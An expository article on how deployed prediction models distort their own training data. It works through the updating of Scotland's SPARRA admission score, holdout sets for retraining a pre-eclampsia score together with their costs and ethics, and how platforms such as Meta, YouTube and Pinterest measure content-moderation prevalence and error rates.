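For a score like SPARRA, the penalty has the unwelcome side effect of pushing scores further below the untreated risk. If the feedback is −1.5, the scores would never settle without a penalty. With δ = 1 they settle at 14%, while the untreated risk is 50%. If everyone responded equally to treatment, the scores would still rank patients correctly, and a GP who started at the top of the list would lose nothing.

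But patients don't all respond equally to treatment. Suppose one patient has an untreated risk of 50% and responds as in the gradual example, while another has a risk of 40% that no treatment can reduce. Without a penalty, their scores settle at 30% and 40%. The second patient then ranks above the first, who is at greater risk without treatment and could be helped.

Hardt also shows how to calculate the untreated risk from the scores, without withholding a score from any patient. If three successive rounds give scores of 39%, 24% and 34%, the first change is −15 points and the second is +10, so the feedback is 10/−15 = −⅔. The untreated risk is then 24 + ⅔ × 39 = 50%. The calculation works only if the response is linear and neither it nor the untreated risk changes between rounds. These are strong assumptions for a score with a decade between versions.

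### Showing doctors the higher score

Liley and colleagues propose keeping version 3 and using version 4 alongside it. Ideally, a GP would act on the version 3 score, then look at the version 4 score and act again. Version 4 would then be predicting what it was trained to predict, the risk that remains after GPs have responded to version 3. Since this is impractical, they suggest giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. Version 3 already does something similar. It has separate models for four overlapping groups, such as the frail elderly and people with long-term conditions, and reports the highest score for anyone who belongs to more than one.

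The researchers found that taking the maximum caused a mild loss of AUROC and calibration compared with version 4 alone. Some loss is expected if the correction works. GPs had lowered the risk of some patients in the test data by acting on version 3, so restoring those patients' old scores makes the predictions look too high. The test cannot show how accurate either option would be after version 3 was withdrawn.

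The rule prevents the main harm. In the gradual example, version 3 gives a risk of 50% and version 4 gives 17%. GPs continue to see 50% and provide the same care, so the actual risk stays at 17%. To maintain this protection, Public Health Scotland would have to keep calculating version 3 indefinitely.

Using the higher of the two versions' scores would also preserve version 3's overestimates. If better medicines have reduced a patient's untreated risk from 50% to 20% since 2012, version 4 may reflect the improvement, but the GP would still see 50%. Adding a new version to the maximum can raise the score for a given record but never lower it. Even random errors push the maximum upward. If two scores were each right on average, with independent errors and a standard deviation of five points, the higher one would be about 2.8 points too high on average. The effect would be smaller for versions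 3 and 4 because they are highly correlated, but it would grow with each version added. GPs with limited time might then spend it on patients with inflated scores rather than on patients who need it more.

Taking the maximum also fails to recover the untreated risk. Suppose that risk has risen to 70% since 2012 while version 3 still gives 50%. With the same response as before, care prompted by version 3 lowers the actual risk to about 37%, and version 4 learns to predict that figure. GPs see 50%, the higher of the two scores, which is still 20 points too low. The rule guarantees only that nobody's score falls below the one version 3 would have given.

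The 2021 paper also examines the fuller strategy of acting on every score in turn, from oldest to newest. In a simplified case, this gradually brings everyone to the same level of risk, at a cost that could be arbitrarily high. With some patterns of response, the scores fluctuate chaotically instead.

Liley and colleagues consider more direct ways to recover the untreated risk. A health service could calculate scores in January, record patients' condition again in February after doctors have acted, and relate later admissions to the February records. But Scotland's central data would show a changed prescription and not a change in blood pressure. A health service could also fix the intervention in advance, such as by telling doctors to stop a certain drug whenever the score exceeds 50%, but regulators might then treat the score as a medical device. Or it could leave a random group of patients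 without scores, which researchers have worked out in detail for pre-eclampsia.

### What happened to version 4

The plan in 2024 was to introduce version 4 nationwide as a fixed model, with new scores every month but no regular retraining. This avoids rapid swings like those in the table and postpones the problem until the next replacement. The researchers had to train version 4 a second time before its release because taking the trained model out of the secure environment where they had built it could have leaked patient information. They rebuilt the inputs from the same source data and checked that the new model performed like the original, so this retraining did not remove the influence of version 3.

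There appears to be no public record of whether GPs now receive the higher of the two scores. The 2024 paper states only that they "could" receive it. The developers' undated project page, the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, describes version 4 as soon to be deployed, "replacing SPARRAv3", and does not mention using the higher score. Taken literally, this would be the direct replacement that the developers warned against, though a short web page may have left out the detail. Engineers who build version 5 will need to know which score GPs saw, because the training data will include the care that score prompted.

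## Pre-eclampsia screening and how many patients to leave without a score

The developers of Scotland's version 4 had no recent records of patients whose GPs lacked a score. Three of them, Samuel Emerson, Louis Aslett and James Liley, have also studied how a health service could keep collecting such records. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors never receive the score. These patients get ordinary care, and engineers train the next model on their records alone. Unlike the random release of flagged payments, a holdout includes people at every level of risk, and doctors remain free to treat anyone they are worried about.

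The main example is pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and can seriously harm mother and baby. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to some women. A score called ASPRE, based on early-pregnancy ultrasound scans and other information, helps doctors choose whom to treat. The score will need updating as the population changes, and naive updating could leave women worse off than if it had never existed. In a deliberately exaggerated example, women whose risk was 60% before the score existed get a falsely reassuring score of 2% after the update, and their risk rises to 70%.

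A model trained on the holdout avoids this, but it predicts the risk under ordinary care, not the risk without treatment. Suppose doctors already give aspirin to every woman who has had pre-eclampsia before. Those women will do fairly well in the holdout, so the new model will give them fairly low scores. A doctor who stopped the aspirin because of a low score would put them in danger, so the score is safe to use only for adding to the usual care.

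### Why untreated patients are no substitute

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why it doesn't work for a health service to score everyone and train the next model on the women who happened not to receive aspirin, even when the records show who was treated. Doctors decide whom to treat partly on information that the model lacks, so the women they leave untreated are not typical of women with the same score.

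Suppose 1,000 women look identical to the model. Doctors can see something reassuring about 300 of them, whose risk is 2%. The other 700 have a 10% risk, which aspirin would lower to 4%. Under ordinary care, doctors give aspirin to 200 of the 700, and 64 of the 1,000 women develop pre-eclampsia, or 6.4%. When the score is high, doctors give aspirin to all 700, leaving only the 300 women with a 2% risk untreated. A model trained on those 300 predicts a 2% risk instead of 6.4%.

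If doctors followed the score strictly, no woman above the threshold would go untreated. Giving or withholding aspirin at random would solve both problems, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this even worse than a holdout, because it overrides the doctor's judgement. Randomisation may be more acceptable when the intervention is mild. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a hospital readmission score, where patients could be randomly assigned to a follow-up appointment after five days or an ordinary discharge.

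Untreated patients can still be useful for checking an existing model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) recommends comparing predictions with outcomes among untreated patients who have similar recorded features, instead of averaging over all of them. This works if doctors decide whom to treat using only the record, or if the bias from anything else they know stays constant over time. If the bias is constant, monitoring can still detect that the model has gotten worse, but a new model trained on those patients would inherit the bias.

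Some doctors may choose not to use ASPRE, and their patients could serve as a ready-made holdout if both the patients and their care are typical.

### The cost of holding patients out

A larger holdout produces a better model but leaves more patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total expected cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the number of patients in one period between updates, and n is the number held out. k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient with a score trained on n held-out patients. In the pre-eclampsia example, the cost is the number of cases, so k₁ and k₂(n) are risks. The held-out women come from the end of one period and the women who benefit come from the next, so the formula assumes that the next holdout will be about the same size.

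The effect of holding out one more patient is the derivative:

ℓ′(n) = [k₁ − k₂(n)] + (N − n)k₂′(n)

The first term is the harm to that patient from having no score. The second is the change in everyone else's risk from a slightly better model, which is negative because more data lowers the risk. With very few held-out patients, the model is worse than ordinary care, so going without a score helps the patient and both terms are negative. Enlarging the holdout then reduces the total harm. When nearly everyone is held out, almost nobody is left to benefit from a better model, so enlarging the holdout further increases the total harm. The total is lowest at a holdout size between these extremes.

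This argument assumes that a model trained on enough data beats ordinary care, that more data always helps but with diminishing returns, and that the care of held-out patients doesn't depend on how many there are. Doctors who have used a score for years might learn its patterns and apply them to patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this, because the next model can learn a lasting change in doctors' habits like any other change in ordinary care.

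The paper's pre-eclampsia example is a hypothetical health service that covers 5 million people, with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, so N is 400,000. The expected number of cases is lowest, at 8,177, with a holdout of 12,684 women (90% interval 10,811 to 14,556). In the table, only the row for 12,684 comes from the paper. The rows for other holdout sizes are approximate, because they use a curve fitted to the risks and the optimum that the paper reports.

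| Women held out | Risk with the score | Cases among held-out women | Cases among the others | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.070% | 47 | 8,239 | 8,286 |
| 5,000 | 2.047% | 118 | 8,086 | 8,204 |
| 12,684 | 2.034% | 299 | 7,878 | 8,177 |
| 30,000 | 2.027% | 706 | 7,500 | 8,206 |
| 100,000 | 2.022% | 2,354 | 6,065 | 8,419 |

The exact size of the holdout matters little. More than doubling it to 30,000 adds only about 29 cases over five years. A second method, which doesn't assume a shape for the learning curve, gave a best size of 13,313 with 8,164 cases. The paper's 2023 preprint gave 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438) with 8,172 cases, which may be why the recommendation in the published abstract is still "around 10,000". Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because the total number of cases rises more steeply when the holdout is too small than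 when it is too large.

### How many extra cases the held-out women bear

The risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% for women in the holdout and 2.034% for women with the score. Across the 12,684 women in the holdout, that difference of 0.32 percentage points means about 41 extra cases. In return, the holdout provides about 299 cases unaffected by the score for training the next model.

The figure of 41 extra cases is uncertain because k₁ is reported inconsistently. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate it as 0.0235 but later print the result of the same formula as 0.02. The preprint has 0.0235 in one place and 0.022 in the other. The published inputs produce 0.0235, and 0.02 may be that number rounded, but if k₁ were exactly 0.02, women would have done better without the score. With a k₁ of 0.022, a holdout of 12,684 would have about 21 extra cases.

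The two risks also come from different populations. For ordinary care, the researchers used a study of 8,775 women, of whom 239, or 2.7%, developed pre-eclampsia. They assumed that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest risk, and estimated that this group would include about 20% of cases under existing guidelines. For care with the score, they started from the original ASPRE data, in which 2.46% of women developed the condition. Part of the score's apparent benefit therefore comes from a lower starting rate. If both groups start from 2.46%, the risk under ordinary care is about 2.15%, and there are about 15 extra cases in the holdout.

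That correction would also justify a larger holdout, because each held-out woman would lose less. On the fitted curve, the best size would rise to roughly 23,000, well outside the published interval. A holdout of that size would result in only about eight fewer cases in total than one of 12,684, so the original recommendation would still be good.

The figures for aspirin's effect are also inconsistent. The text gives the risk with aspirin as 63% of the untreated risk, but the calculation uses 37%. If 63% is correct, the benefit of better targeting is about 40% smaller than calculated.

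The learning curve came from synthetic data because the original ASPRE records are not public. The researchers simulated women with similar characteristics, assigned them pre-eclampsia at realistic rates, and trained models on samples of different sizes. A model trained on about 100 simulated women did no better than ordinary care. The real records might produce a flatter or steeper curve, so a health service that had them should estimate the curve directly before choosing a holdout size.

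The timing of the holdout also involves a compromise. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would hold women out late in the five-year period, so that the training data are recent when the new model comes into use. But this gives no early warning if the current model fails in its second year. Feng and colleagues point out that monitoring, unlike periodic validation, can aim to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model, and for that purpose speed matters most. Spreading 12,684 held-out women evenly over five years would give some warning, but with about 211 women and five cases a month, only a drastic change would be detectable.

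### How the cost grows with the population

Larger populations need proportionally smaller holdouts. Count only the excess cases, meaning those above the number that would occur if doctors knew every patient's true risk. If a model trained on n patients causes c/n excess cases per patient, and having no score causes k₁, the total is lowest when

n = √(cN / k₁)

A population 100 times larger therefore needs a holdout only ten times larger.

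Changes in the true risk between updates cause further excess cases, which a larger holdout cannot prevent. Only more frequent updates can reduce them, and each update needs its own holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with the right balance of update frequency and holdout size, excess cases grow no faster than N to the power 2/3. Suppose the population grows a thousandfold, and the health service updates ten times as often with a holdout ten times as large each time. It then holds out 100 times as many patients in total. Each model's error falls to a tenth but affects 1,000 times as many people, so excess cases from model error also grow 100-fold. Excess cases from outdated models grow 100-fold too, because the true risk has only a tenth of the time to change between updates. Excess cases per patient therefore fall to a tenth.

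Without a holdout, excess cases grow at least in proportion to the population. If the health service never updates its model, the model becomes outdated, and having more patients does not correct it. Naive updating fails because it cannot produce two good models in a row, since an accurate model spoils the data used to fit the next one. An inaccurate model harms patients straight away, so any two consecutive periods carry some minimum harm per patient that no amount of data can remove.

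These results depend on several assumptions:

- The true risk changes over time by an amount that matters.
- The risk and the mix of patients both change gradually.
- A model's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n.
- A perfect score would reduce the number of bad outcomes.
- Excess cases are proportional to the model's average squared error.
- Patients arrive at a steady rate, and the number held out is the same in each period.

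Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Excess cases need only stay between two limits that depend on the error, though the exact growth rate then changes. If the true risk never changes, the best policy is to keep the old model, but naive updating still does harm. The assumption about error is more fragile. If the type of model is too simple to represent the true risk, its error stops falling at some point, and excess cases grow in proportion to the population even with a holdout.

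The 2/3 result also requires more frequent updates as the population grows, so it does not apply to the five-year schedule proposed for ASPRE. Frequent updates may be difficult in the European Union, where, according to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, each new version needs separate approval. They prove a weaker result for a fixed schedule. If updates are frequent enough, the holdout, unlike the alternatives, does almost as well in a large population as a hypothetical method that could observe unscored patients without making anyone worse off.

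The researchers also simulated 200,000 people over 50 time steps, with a new model every ten steps. Excess cases rose gradually without updating and sharply with naive updating. With a holdout, they stayed low except for a brief rise at the end of each cycle, when some people had no score.

Their claim that a holdout often has no serious alternative assumes that nobody can record how doctors respond to the score. They accept that other methods could have fewer drawbacks if records were better or the true risk stayed constant.

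### The ethics of withholding a score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use a holdout, because a badly updated model exposes everyone to wrong predictions, while a holdout limits the harm to a small group. In the pre-eclampsia example, 3.2% of women would be held out, with about one extra case for every 310 of them. Before the random draw, each woman's chance of becoming an extra case would therefore be about one in 10,000. If she were not held out, she would benefit from a score built on earlier women's records. Most people would probably accept that arrangement if asked in advance.

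The difficulty is that a doctor treats one patient at a time. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the objections. Aslett and Liley co-wrote both papers. If an accurate score is available, the doctor has a duty to the patient to consider it. The held-out patient loses something useful for the sake of future patients. A patient who doesn't know about the holdout might also reasonably expect a score, so withholding it without explanation strains the doctor's duty to be truthful.

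Asking for consent would answer much of this but could bias the holdout, because volunteers differ from other patients. A model trained on volunteers might work poorly for groups that seldom volunteer. In the UK, doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, and developers don't always need it to train one on health records. Chislett and colleagues accept, however, that withholding a score may ethically require consent. But they also think an unbiased model requires selecting patients at random without consent, so a health service has to decide whether consent or an unbiased model matters more.

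Holding out whole hospitals or regions would at least give neighbouring patients the same care, and cluster trials already work this way. But the quality of care would then depend on where a patient lived, and a few regions might not represent the country.

Researchers usually justify a randomized trial by equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. A holdout for updating a successful model has no such justification. If the score helps patients, withholding it is a known disadvantage, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. Chislett and colleagues reply that a holdout is meant to keep an existing service from getting worse, whereas a trial is meant to produce new knowledge. That distinction is reasonable for a health service, but it does little for the patients left without a score.

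For some outcomes they would allow no holdout, even with consent. Their example is an Epic model that calculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff may have only minutes to act, and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. Ruling out a holdout amounts to making k₁ infinite in the cost formula. They find a holdout much easier to defend for SPARRA, because an emergency admission is usually months away and the score is a small part of a GP's decision. Pre-eclampsia falls between the two. It can be life-threatening, but doctors have months to notice the danger and can prescribe aspirin without a score.

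The hospitals with the strongest reasons to avoid a holdout also risk the most harm from a bad update. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that the more a patient would suffer from having no score, the more patients in general will suffer from an inaccurate one.

### Has any health system done it?

No health system appears to have kept a continuing holdout to retrain a model, and the ASPRE plan is still only a calculation. The closest examples come from the introduction of new models, when doctors don't yet know whether a score helps. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced an emergency admission score to general practices in random order, so practices still waiting for it served as the comparison. The staggered introduction of the warning system in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* also provided a comparison group, though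 not through a randomized trial.

Both projects aimed to measure whether the model helped patients, but the same records could train a later version. Once every practice or hospital has the model, there are no new records of unscored patients. To keep collecting them, a health service would have to withhold a score it already believed in from some patients, as Adyen does with its control payments. The health service would have to justify additional cases of disease, whereas Adyen can put a price on the resulting fraud.

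## Content moderation and the sampling of what people actually see

Social media platforms can learn more without a holdout than a health service can, because a reviewer can still read a removed post and judge whether it broke the rules. But the platform can't observe how the public would have reacted to the post, including how many people would have seen it and how many would have reported it.

### How removal changes the record

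A post removed at upload gets no views, so no user can report it. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, between 65% and 81% of the videos YouTube removed each quarter from late 2017 to the end of 2019 had no views. YouTube judged that those videos broke its rules, but it doesn't know how many people would have watched them.

The filter also distorts the data on the posts that stay up. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) describe this effect at Facebook, where they worked, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*. The share of posts that break the rules normally rises with the classifier's score, but among the remaining posts it often drops at the top of the range, because Facebook has already removed most of the violations there. Suppose 1,000 posts score above 0.9 and 900 of them are violations. Facebook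 removes 880 of the violations, along with 20 harmless posts. Only 20 of the remaining 100 posts are violations, so a model trained on them would estimate a 20% risk for posts in this range, when the true figure is 90%.

Putting the removed posts back into the training data solves this problem, but they need labels. The easiest method is to label every automatic removal as a violation. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. If automatic removals were equally accurate, about 9% of these labels would be wrong.

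In its *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube says machine learning helps it find content similar to what it has already removed. Both human evaluators and machine learning help train its systems on new data, though the company doesn't say whether automatic removals are used as training labels. A filter that looks for similar content may miss a new kind of abuse, so YouTube also has a team that watches the news, social media and user reports for new trends.

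Appeals are a poor substitute for a random check because they come only from people who object. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, of which 100 are mistakes. Thirty of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 30 of the other 900. The platform reverses half of the decisions it reviews, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies in the European Union overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That figure is compatible with a much lower error rate across all removals. Some appeals concern missed violations, but only when someone has seen the post and complained. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists posts that platforms left up among the disputes it accepts.

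Reviewing a sample of removed posts avoids this bias. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers label a sample of the removed content, sometimes with two people judging the same post and a third settling any disagreement. *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Meta estimates the number of wrongful removals by measuring precision separately for each type of violation. This matters because spam makes up so much of the total. If Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million violent threats with 70% precision, overall precision would be about 94%. Applying that figure to the threats would give about 450,000 wrongful removals instead of 2.4 million.

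### Counting the violations that people see

A platform can find out what the filter misses by drawing random views and having people label what was on the screen. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The labels give an estimate of prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content. This includes views of posts that Facebook removed too late, posts that it reviewed and wrongly left up, and posts that nobody detected or reported.

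YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated share of views that go to videos that break the rules, excluding spam. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three platforms that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

Platforms measure prevalence after their filters have acted, so a low figure could mean an excellent filter or very little abuse to begin with. Even labeling every removed post would not give the filter's recall measured by views, because nobody knows how many views those posts would have had.

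The sample has to be large, because it must contain about 100 violations to give a relative error of 10%. Rosen (2021) reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that hate speech accounted for about 0.05% of views on Facebook in 2021. At that rate, finding 100 violations takes about 200,000 randomly chosen views. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to 10% on either side would take nearly four times as many views.

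Facebook had far fewer labels than that for each of its hundreds of policies. Torabi and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 1,000 new labels per policy per day. For a violation that appears once in 10,000 posts, a random sample of that size would contain no examples on nine days out of ten. They measured the share of posts rather than views, but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers therefore pooled labels, but only over about 30 days, because a longer period could hide a sudden rise. They grouped posts by classifier score and used a method that never estimates a rate of exactly zero, even for a group with no known violations. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.03%, 30,000 labels still gave a 95% interval about 0.04 percentage points wide, wider than the prevalence itself. For such rare violations, Facebook reported the upper end of the interval to regulators.

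### Sampling where the classifier is suspicious

A platform can reduce the number of labels it needs by sampling more heavily among views with high classifier scores. It then weights each sampled view by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Stripe does with released payments, so the estimate stays right on average. YouTube divides views into four risk groups, plus a fifth for videos without a score, and adjusts the sample sizes daily using the previous 90 days' results. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, illustrates the method with a hypothetical day of 4,000 sampled views. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures in that example.

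| Risk group | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Violations found | Violations found by simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | About 24 | 8 |

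The standard error is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Simple random sampling would need about 6,850 views to do as well. Over a quarter, 4,000 views a day should give a margin of about 0.011 percentage points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube published for early 2021, when its estimated rate was 0.18%. (Barnett's conclusion gives the rate as 0.01%, apparently by mistake.)

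The method finds three times as many violations, but fewer of the ones the classifier scores as low-risk. The lowest-risk group contains a fifth of all violating views, yet reviewers find only about one of them a day. If a new kind of abuse made up 2% of violating views and always received a low score, reviewers would see an example about once every ten days. The overall estimate would count it correctly on average, but engineers would wait months for enough examples to train on.

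Pinterest goes further than YouTube by making a post's chance of selection roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a year of use, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. If the same improvement held at a prevalence of 0.05%, it would cut the required sample from 200,000 views to about 58,000.

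Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power in the simulation, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A low-scoring violation then had a tiny chance of being selected and an enormous weight if it was, as did the highest-scoring payments, which Stripe very rarely released.

Pinterest has a language model label the sampled posts, which makes daily measurement affordable. But when violations are rare, even a small rate of false alarms among the labels can swamp the real cases. If r is the labeler's recall, f the share of harmless views it wrongly marks as violations and θ the true prevalence, then

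measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false alarm rate is only 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true value. A platform that knows the recall and false alarm rate can recover the true value by rearranging the formula. But to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% with a relative error of 10%, people would have to label about 100,000 harmless views, which brings back much of the original labeling work. Dobi and colleagues report that most false alarms are borderline posts, so an inflated figure still reflects content that many users would dislike.

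Some violations are hard for any outsider to recognize. A remark that looks friendly may be part of a bullying campaign that only the victim understands. In *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), Meta explains that its prevalence figure covers only cases that reviewers can judge without further information, such as a report from the victim. Sampling more content would not uncover the cases that depend on such information.

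### Why finding 97% of removals first says little about recall

Platforms often publish a proactive detection rate, the share of removed posts that they found before any user reported them. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 23.6%, when the company began publishing it, to more than 97% in 2021. Rosen, then Meta's vice president of integrity, acknowledged that the rate does not show what the company misses.

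A platform's proactive rate, the share of removed posts it finds before users report them, can be high even when its filter misses nearly everything. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful messages. The platform finds and removes 388 before anyone reports them and another 12 after user reports, so its proactive rate is 97% and its recall is 4%. These figures are close to the ones in dispute at Facebook. Documents released by the former employee Frances Haugen included an internal estimate that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook rejected the criticism and pointed to the low prevalence of hate speech in what users see. Both figures could be correct, since a platform can miss most hateful posts while few people see them.

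The proactive rate can also rise without any improvement in detection. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022) announced that the rate for bullying on Facebook had risen from 67% to 76.8% in a quarter, and credited better AI. But total removals had fallen from 9.5 million to 8.2 million. Multiplying the totals by the rates gives about 6.4 million posts that Meta found itself in the first quarter and 6.3 million in the second. Removals that followed user reports fell from about 3.1 million to 1.9 million, which accounts for the higher rate. Prevalence hardly changed, from 0.09% to between 0.08% and 0.09%.

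### What happened when Meta narrowed its scanning

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its proactive scanning on illegal and high-severity violations and rely more on user reports for less severe ones. It required more confidence before removing a post and switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, but it kept proactively hiding some harmful content from teenagers. Meta could still measure what people saw, because prevalence sampling does not depend on the filter's threshold.

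The clearest change was in violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table shows its prevalence alongside Meta's disclosures about enforcement errors of all kinds.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Enforcement errors |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | An estimated 10–20% of removals wrong in December |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | US mistakes down by half since Q4 2024 |
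| Q2 2025 | Increased | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Less than 10% of removals wrong on Facebook, less than 13% on Instagram |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Similar, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | About 9% wrong on Facebook, 8% on Instagram |

Prevalence roughly tripled, but the narrower scanning explains only part of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the first rise to more sharing of such content and to the company's work on reducing mistakes. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise to that work alone. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the third-quarter increase largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labeled the samples. *Integrity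 Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) records that better training had also raised measured prevalence in 2024, before the policy change.

Prevalence then fell in the fourth quarter of 2025, after Meta adjusted its proactive detection, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This is further evidence that the amount of scanning affects what people see. Meta attributed the 2026 rise to "real world events". It had announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so the 2026 figures may not be fully comparable with earlier ones.

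Other types of violation changed less. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, when reviewers' labeling changed. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement.

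The improvement in errors is also hard to judge. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes much less content will make fewer mistakes. If removals fall by half and precision stays the same, wrongful removals fall by half too. Meta did report fewer removals in many areas in early 2025. The later precision figures partly answer the objection, since the error rate was 8% or 9%, compared with 10% to 20% before. But the comparison is rough, because the December 2024 estimate left out action against large spam attacks and the newer figures cover most but not all enforcement.

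Meta also relaxed its rules on hate speech at about the same time (Engadget, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*). When a platform permits something it used to ban, prevalence can fall even if people see as much of it. In 2025, YouTube's stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised its violative view rate.

Counts by outsiders don't depend on the platform's current rules. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This doesn't directly contradict Meta, because a count of comments differs from a share of all views, and the two organizations may define hateful content differently. But it is a reason not to treat stable prevalence as proof that users' experience stayed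 the same.

Based on Meta's figures, narrower scanning probably exposed people to more violent content and had little or no effect on bullying. The size of either effect is unknown, because the rules, the reviewers and the news all changed at the same time as the filter.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission says the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish information about their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Platforms had to start collecting data in a common format in July 2025. The first reports in that format were due at the end of February 2026 (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026). The largest platforms must report twice a year, and others at least once a year.

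According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok reported that automated systems, without human review, handled 93.8% of the violating content it acted on in the second half of 2025, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts total removals at 112 million. If the percentages apply to that total, automated systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items.

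The 97.6% is a measure of precision, assuming that TikTok checked a representative sample. It gives no indication of how much the systems missed.

"Accuracy" can also mean the share of all decisions that are correct, which is even less informative. If 0.05% of posts break the rules, a filter that removes nothing is right 99.95% of the time. A regulator would learn more from precision and prevalence together, since precision covers the posts the platform removed and prevalence covers the posts people saw.

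### Withholding enforcement at random

Meta could have separated the effect of its new policy from everything else that changed by narrowing its scanning for a random half of users. Both halves would have had the same rules, reviewers and news events, so any difference in what they saw would have been due to the scanning.

A platform could also use a small holdout to estimate the share of harmful views that its filter prevents. Suppose violations make up 0.05% of views with the filter and 0.5% among randomly chosen viewers who see posts the filter would normally hide. The filter then prevents 90% of violating views. Because violations are ten times as common in the holdout, measuring their rate with a relative error of 10% takes only about 20,000 labeled views. About 100 of those would be violations, or 90 more than the same viewers would have seen with the filter on. In practice the holdout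 would need more views, and so would expose people to more violations, because views of the same viral post are not independent.

The experiment's result depends on whom the platform exempts from the filter. If it switches the filter off for 1% of viewers, people who post abuse still lose 99% of their audience and have little reason to post more, so the experiment would miss any deterrent effect. Switching it off for whole communities would let posters respond, but the estimate would be less precise because there are fewer communities than viewers and they differ more from one another.

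Small differences between two groups are much harder to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in a prevalence of 0.05%, a platform would need about 3 million labeled views in each group. Dobi and colleagues describe a method for experiments at Pinterest that needs fewer labels. Analysts use a labeled sample to estimate how often posts with each risk score are violations, then apply those rates to the unlabeled views in both groups. In a holdout, the analysts would also have to label some views from the holdout itself. Rates estimated while the filter was running would be too low for the highest scores, as in the example where the risk appeared to be 20% instead of 90%, and using them would underestimate the harm that the filter prevents.

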